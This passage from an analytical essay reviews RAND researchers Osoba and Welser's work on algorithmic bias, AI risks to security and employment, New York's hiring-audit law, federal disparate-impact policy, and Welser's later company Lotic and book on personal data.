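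Osoba and Welser write that the study found race multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3 in otherwise comparable cases, but they do not say that this was the victim's race. The figure compares defendants charged with killing white people with defendants charged with killing Black people. For Black defendants compared with others, the same model gave a figure of 1.1. Readers of a report about bias against the people being judged will probably mistake 4.3 for the effect of being a Black defendant. The number also comes from a model with 39 non-racial variables, although Osoba and Welser mention only the 230 in the full analysis. Multiplying the odds by 4.3 raises the chance of a death sentence by a smaller factor, so a 10 per cent chance would become 32 per cent, not 43.

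The raw shares of cases that ended in a death sentence show how much the victim's race mattered.

| | White victim | Black victim |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% |

Overall, 4 per cent of Black defendants and 7 per cent of white defendants received death sentences. An auditor who compared only these rates would have concluded that Georgia treated Black defendants more leniently. The rates are misleading because, as the shares imply, only about one Black defendant in seven had a white victim.

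A federal district court that heard McCleskey's challenge found serious flaws in the study. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still upheld the sentence, five to four. Osoba and Welser say the Court ruled this way because the study did not show that race was a causal factor in McCleskey's own sentence. The Court did hold that statistics could show only a risk that race had affected a particular decision. But to win on equal protection, McCleskey also had to prove that "the decisionmakers in his case acted with discriminatory purpose." Even a perfect causal account might not meet that standard. A ZIP code, for example, can cause a bank to refuse someone without anyone at the bank intending to disadvantage a group.

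The Court also noted that it accepts statistics more readily in employment cases, where one employer applies fairly uniform criteria and gets a chance to explain a disparity. Baldus's figures combined the decisions of hundreds of juries, and courts cannot call jurors to testify about their motives. A statewide risk score is more like the employer because it applies one rule to everyone, and an expert can rerun it with a different input. An audit of such a score would avoid some of the Court's objections to the Baldus study, though it still could not prove what anyone intended.

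### "Regulatory restraint"

Osoba and Welser expect the risk of bias to continue as long as artificial agents play a growing role and "remain unregulated", yet they call for "regulatory restraint". They urge restraint because any remedy ties algorithms more closely to social values, and someone has to decide which values.

*Algorithmic Bias a Rising Concern for Ed-Tech Field, RAND Researchers Say* (Herold, 2017) reports Welser's own view, from an interview with Education Week about educational software. He thought it was too early to regulate the field or to require every product to be tested for disparate impact. But he wanted people to start agreeing on when a product needs a test: "Is it when 300 children use your product? Or 100,000 children?" In the meantime, he didn't want teachers to hand complete control to the computer.

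Part of his question is statistical. If a tenth of the pupils belong to a minority and the software offers advanced lessons to half of all pupils, the standard error of the minority's rate is about 9 points with 300 users, 1.6 points with 10,000 and 0.5 points with 100,000. A test at 300 users would catch only gross unfairness, but waiting until 100,000 would expose thousands of children to faults that a much earlier test could have found. The timing should also depend on the stakes, so a tool that decides who gets into a school should be tested sooner than one that picks the next spelling exercise.

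### New York makes audits compulsory

In 2021, New York City adopted Local Law 144, which regulates automated tools used in hiring and promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool, what it assesses and how to request an alternative.

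The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity and compares them as ratios, much as in the four-fifths example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool gets 0.67 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can therefore fall outside it.

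That exemption made early compliance almost impossible to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

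In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, some concerning the auditors' independence or their data. Since all 32 companies had published something, the comparison shows weak checking by the department but provides little evidence about employers that published nothing.

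The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate those the comptroller had flagged.

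DLA Piper nevertheless expected stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* also predicted a more aggressive department, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. That prediction concerns the department's work in general, and the department will still have to determine which hiring tools the law covers.

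New York's experience counts against the idea that auditing results makes regulation much easier. The ratio is simple, but whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use a tool, which can't be determined from its results. Enforcement also relies on complaints from applicants, who usually can't see the fault they would need to report. The experience is weaker evidence against audits themselves, because too few employers published one to show what widespread auditing would achieve.

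### Federal policy turns against disparate impact

New York's audits measure disparate impact, which the federal government has been abandoning as a basis for enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The order covered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination.

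On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further and concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of that law was unconstitutional. The office named the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule, in its opinion. The department objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and argued that this pressured them to discriminate by race. Its position brings employment law closer to the test of purpose in McCleskey, although the Court had treated employment cases differently.

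Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion also leaves private and state-law claims in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue on that basis.

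Federal agencies have continued to retreat. The FTC renounced discrimination cases based on disparate impact (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), a change Appel reported in August (2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring procedures (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

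If those guidelines are withdrawn, the four-fifths rule will lose its main federal endorsement. Employers in New York City will still have to publish their ratios, and applicants who sue can still offer such figures as evidence. But applicants will have to find the disparity and pay for the case themselves, because the federal agencies that can investigate a hiring tool are giving up cases that depend on its results alone.

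## Expert judgement on security and work, and Welser's views since RAND

In December 2017 Osoba and Welser followed their report on bias with a broader paper, *The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work*, which relies mainly on expert judgement. RAND colleagues from economics, psychology, political science, mathematics, design and other fields brainstormed about AI and how it might change society. Osoba and Welser combined these ideas with a review of earlier research and focused on security and employment. Herold (2017), in *If the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Work is Unclear*, described the result as smart people distilling the ideas of other smart people, and "not original new research".

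An exercise like this can reveal risks that a single discipline would overlook, but not how likely they are. Even agreement among the participants may mean little. Suppose 11 experts each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time, but if ten of them follow the first speaker, that falls to 60 per cent. The RAND group shared an employer and discussed the questions together, so they probably fell between these two cases.

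### Security and dependence

One security concern is that an attacker who cannot break into a system may still corrupt the data it learns from, as pranksters did with Tay. Artificial agents can also help propagandists choose which message to send to whom, and let the police watch far more people than officers could follow themselves.

Osoba and Welser worry about this surveillance's effect on legal rights. Defendants in American criminal trials may confront the witnesses against them, and some drivers objected that nobody can cross-examine a red-light camera. California's Supreme Court rejected a related objection in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), holding that the camera's evidence was not hearsay. Osoba and Welser also cite a 2016 case in which Dallas police used a robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman. This example is weaker because officers steered the robot by remote control, so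 it has little to do with AI.

Osoba and Welser drew four themes from these discussions. One is that artificial agents multiply attention. A guard can watch perhaps a dozen screens, while software can scan thousands of cameras. People find it hard to foresee the effects of a system that takes in so much more than they do. Another theme is that dependence on artificial agents can make a society less resilient. For example, automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010. Automation bias makes people slower to notice such failures.

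Adding more artificial agents to catch the errors may not help. A system that regulates another may have to be just as complex, and it would then need regulating too. Osoba and Welser therefore recommend, at a minimum, telling people where an artificial agent acts alone or controls what information they see. More tentatively, they suggest keeping people involved in regulating critical systems.

They also expected AI to disrupt the economy quickly and saw a case for "designing robust adaptive regulatory schemes to match the pace of technological progress". The last theme is where AI researchers choose to work. Countries that attract them gain an advantage, so governments have a reason to compete for them.

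### Which jobs machines can do

Osoba and Welser call the record of forecasts about automation "pretty abysmal". In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers would struggle to drive in traffic, but within a few years companies were testing driverless cars. People also tend to misjudge what is difficult for a machine. Computers mastered chess before face recognition, although chess takes people far more concentration.

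Estimates of how many jobs are at risk of automation vary widely with the method used. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their figure for the United States alone was also 9 per cent, so the choice of countries does not explain the gap.

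Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while Arntz and her colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers do. Suppose a machine can do most of a typical bookkeeper's work. A researcher who rates the occupation will count all 100 bookkeepers in a town as high risk. If 80 of them also advise clients or settle disputes, which the machine can't do, a researcher who looks at individual jobs will count only 20. The task-based method is better for predicting who will lose a job entirely, though it can miss bookkeepers an employer dismisses because each remaining one now does twice the work.

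Osoba and Welser proposed their own framework, drawing on RAND research into how workers handle surprises. It rates an occupation by its "chaos", meaning how many different tasks or situations a worker must handle, how complex they are and how often the worker must switch between them. It also rates how quickly the worker must respond.

| | Long response time (days or weeks) | Short response time (seconds or minutes) |
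|---|---|---|
| Low chaos | Accountant: the easiest kind of job for AI to automate | Assembly-line worker: factories have automated such work for decades |
| High chaos | Legal professional: hard, but the machine has time to plan | Teacher: the hardest to automate |

The reasoning is that a machine in a chaotic job has to decide what to do next as well as how to do it, and a short deadline leaves less time to decide. This is plausible, but Osoba and Welser did not test it against past automation, for instance by rating the occupations of 1980 and checking which ones machines had since taken over. "Chaos" also has no unit, so two people can rate the same job differently. Herold lists truck drivers among the vulnerable workers, yet a driver in a crowded city has to react within seconds to unpredictable traffic.

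Programming is a harder case for the framework. Programmers read unfamiliar code, look for faults and work out what a client meant, usually with days to do it. That puts them near the legal professional, so their work should be harder to automate than an accountant's. But AI agents, models that can operate other software, now write, run and repair programs for hours with little supervision, partly because they can test a program and try again until it works. Osoba and Welser note elsewhere in the paper that AI does best when the results are easy to judge, but neither of their scales measures this. A third scale for ease of checking would improve the framework.

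Call centres show the weakness of rating whole occupations. A chatbot can reset passwords and pass harder problems, such as a card charged three times, to a person. Even a large shift to chatbots may have a modest effect on employment. If chatbots take 30 per cent of calls while the total grows by 20 per cent, the number left for people falls by only 16 per cent. Companies also move call centres between countries, so a fall in one country's employment may not be due to AI. The National Academies (2025) concluded that researchers need better measurements of how and when AI affects the workforce.

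By 2025 Welser's own advice was closer to the task-based view. In *Why Your Stories Matter More Than Technology Ever Will*, he told the podcaster Varn that he had advised a student worried about a career in accounting to assume that machines would take over anything rule-based. He expected judgements about risk to be much harder to automate, partly because few firms would want to hand them over. He did not think all jobs would disappear, because people have always added new tasks on top of the ones they automated. That history is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the new tasks will go to the people who lost the old ones, or that machines won't learn those tasks too.

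### Intelligence, action and the people who set the goals

Welser describes a "data supply chain" with four stages. Raw data are noisy, information is the signal in them, intelligence puts the signal in context, and wisdom is intelligence that someone can act on. He told Varn that large language models had reached intelligence but not wisdom, because a person still had to decide what to do with the answer.

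It is no longer safe to assume that a person makes the last decision. A chatbot that recommends a flight leaves the purchase to its user, but an agent with access to a browser and a bank card can buy the ticket. Whether a person makes the last decision now depends more on the permissions people give the system than on what the model can do. Welser may still have a point if wisdom means good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing, but then a system's ability to act without that judgement is a reason to worry.

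His main concern is the goals people set for AI. He told Varn that the frightening part is "not the AI, it's the people who are setting those conditions". A company that tells a system to maximise clicks will get clicks, regardless of the effect on users. He also thinks that men have too often set the objectives for health technology without understanding women's needs, and that the result can meet those objectives very well and still be terrible for women.

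Another of his examples is doubtful. He said that in about 2016 researchers told an AI to make an impenetrable code and it locked them out because nobody had told it to let them in, though he invited listeners to correct him. The closest match seems to be *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, by Martín Abadi and David Andersen of Google (2016). But Abadi and Andersen did build in access for the intended recipient, training one neural network to send messages that a second could read and a third could not. The cleaning robot in the 2017 report is a better example of a badly chosen objective, even though it is imaginary.

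Welser rejects the idea that AI is beyond human control. He said that if it did something terrible, that would be "only because we let it", since people could decide today to constrain it severely. He is right that nothing forces a company to build or release a system, but "we" includes many people who don't act together. A company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't, and a developer who has published a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Welser acknowledged that one could talk for ten hours about why people do not impose the constraints, but those reasons determine whether they ever will.

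Welser looks to government for control over who sets the objectives, telling Varn, "I don't know how to do that other than policy." In 2017 he had thought it too early to regulate educational software, and he and Osoba had called for restraint. His view has changed less than this contrast suggests, because they already favoured adaptive regulation in their December 2017 paper. In 2025 Welser was still asking mainly for informed politicians and labels, and did not call for bans or compulsory tests.

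He told Strong, in *The Future Is Now*, that members of Congress need to be fluent in AI without being experts, even if that takes a weekly tutorial. He said they should help the public by requiring labels like those on food. The simplest label would read "AI inside", and a company would have to warn callers that they were about to speak to an artificial agent. A fuller label would cover where a company stores people's data, how it uses the data, whether it resells the data and what the data are worth. Such labels would help people choose between products, but they wouldn't show whether a health app works as well for women as for men, so somebody would still have to audit its results.

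### Stories as data

Welser's other main idea since RAND is that spoken stories are "maybe the purest source of data about oneself". By a story he means a minute or two of honest talk about what someone is feeling or doing. In Stories and Strategies' *AI that Maps the Mind* (2025), he explained that his fitness trackers record how many steps he takes and how fast his heart beats, but not why. He told The CEO Magazine that he prefers speech to writing because people can polish a text message a hundred times before they send it, but when speaking they can only add to what they have already said.

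Stories contain things that a step counter misses, but people often don't know why they did something, so their explanations can be wrong. Welser accepts part of this. He distinguishes honest stories from performances for an audience, and he has the motto "consider that you might be wrong" tattooed on his arm. His 2017 argument about data diets also applies, because software that learns about someone from that person's own stories can absorb their blind spots.

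Lotic tries to get around this by combining speech with other records, such as data from wearable devices or the weather. Welser gave Strong an example of what he'd like to learn from it: that morning exercise leaves him in a negative mood for more than 30 hours, while evening exercise leaves him in a good mood for about 20. He thinks this is far more useful than hearing that he is in the 68th percentile of men his age in Austin.

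Studying one person avoids an error that Osoba and Welser described in 2017, in which an algorithm fits the majority and misjudges everyone else, but it leaves very little data. Suppose someone exercises on 30 mornings and 30 evenings and is in a good mood after 12 of the morning sessions and 18 of the evening ones. If the time of day made no difference and good and bad moods were equally likely, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The person may also exercise early only on busy days, in which case the work could be spoiling their mood. Tossing a coin each day to decide when to exercise would be a better test.

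### What Lotic offers and what it has shown

Welser is describing his own product, so he has a commercial interest in these views. Lotic prompts people to talk for a minute or two, analyses what they say and reports patterns back to them. Its analysis software is called the Wisdom Engine, according to Startup Stories from the Treehouse's *The Paradox of AI*. The company also designed two small recording devices, the Locke and the Locke Pro, and it describes its products together as a "well-being ecosystem". Welser hired behavioural scientists before software engineers, and he calls Lotic an "anti-tech" technology company because it aims to serve its users instead of selling their attention.

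The public can try a demonstration version free. Organisations pay a monthly fee for each person they enrol and can get a summary of how their workforce or community is feeling. Welser says this summary does not identify anyone. Ensuring that takes care, because even averages can reveal an individual's score. If ten employees have an average stress score of 5.0, and the remaining nine average 4.5 after one leaves, the employer can work out that the person who left scored 9.5. Statisticians can prevent this by adding random noise or refusing to report on small groups, but Welser did not explain which methods Lotic uses.

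When a member of a boxing gym asked Welser to find a lost recording, he replied that he couldn't, because Lotic's encryption prevents him from seeing who has said what. His answer is reassuring, but an outside security audit would be stronger evidence. He was wrong to tell Stories and Strategies that everything people type into ChatGPT becomes "open source". Open-source material is available for anyone to inspect and reuse, while a private chat goes only to the company that runs the service, which is reason enough for caution.

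Welser told Strong that tens of thousands of people had used the system and that one had credited it with saving a marriage. He also cited company studies in which groups of people who regularly spoke or wrote honestly about their lives became less anxious and depressed. He added that not everyone improves and that Lotic does not diagnose or prevent depression. He told Stories and Strategies that the universities of Pennsylvania, Princeton and Johns Hopkins had checked the company's work, but he didn't say what they had found. The two hosts had tried the system for a week and liked it, though one of them sometimes needed 15 minutes to think of a two-sentence answer.

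No independent trial of Lotic appears to have been published, and the company's results are hard to interpret without a comparison group. People often sign up for help when they feel unusually bad. If someone's anxiety score varies between 7 and 13 and averages 10, and they join at 13, they will probably score lower a month later whatever they do. Even a real benefit might come from talking honestly rather than from the software, and Welser says people can talk honestly in front of a mirror.

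Randomised trials of this type of product are possible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or voice, with personal or other topics, and measured outcomes such as loneliness. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, ran a randomised trial at several institutions, but two of the team worked for Flourish Science, a wellbeing company, so the trial was not fully independent. The most useful trial of Lotic would compare people who use it with people who spend the same few minutes a day on an ordinary diary.

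Welser's warnings about AI are another reason for such a test. He worries that people who let AI think for them lose the ability to think for themselves, and told Stories and Strategies that he was weaning himself off it. He said a friend could no longer answer a question without consulting ChatGPT. Lotic is supposed to make people think harder about themselves, but some users may come to wait for its insights instead of reflecting on their own. A trial could check how well users reflect after they stop using it.

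### "The Story Economy"

Welser also wants people to earn money from their data. He has suggested that personal data could serve as a form of currency and soften the effect of AI on employment, according to Tunny, in *Exploring the Future of Personalized AI w/ Lotic CEO Bill Welser*. He told Strong that users accept free services because they have no idea what their data are worth. If Instagram made $130 a day from him, he asked, why not switch to a rival that paid him $50 of it? He admitted that he had made up the numbers, and they are far too high. At $130 a day, 100 million users would bring in about $4.7 trillion a year, several times the revenue of the largest company in the world. If a platform earned $200 a year from each user and shared half, each would get $100, which might be fair but would replace little of a lost wage.

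He developed the idea in *The Story Economy*, which Radius Book Group published on 28 October 2025. Welser (2025) argues that people should take power back from large technology companies and use technology to narrow the gaps in health care, education and wealth. In its review, Kirkus Reviews explains that people's personal stories would become "currency" in a "story-based marketplace". The reviewer found the book well researched and its criticism of modern technology convincing, but thought that his promise to "rearrange capitalism" might be overly ambitious.

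He had told Stories and Strategies that the book was not a pitch for Lotic and that the aim was to create new wealth, not redistribute existing wealth. The CEO Magazine's profile suggests where some of that wealth might come from. Lotic would score how well people know themselves, and companies could target products more cheaply at those who agreed to share their data. Companies might save money this way, but users would get a share only if they could bargain for it, and a company that can choose among millions of stories has little reason to pay much for any one.

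Selling a story also means giving up some of the privacy that Lotic promises. Welser pointed out to Strong that data from a period-tracking app could reveal that a woman was pregnant and then was not, which could be dangerous in a state where abortion is illegal. A buyer might pay well for such data, and a woman who needed the money would find the offer hardest to refuse.
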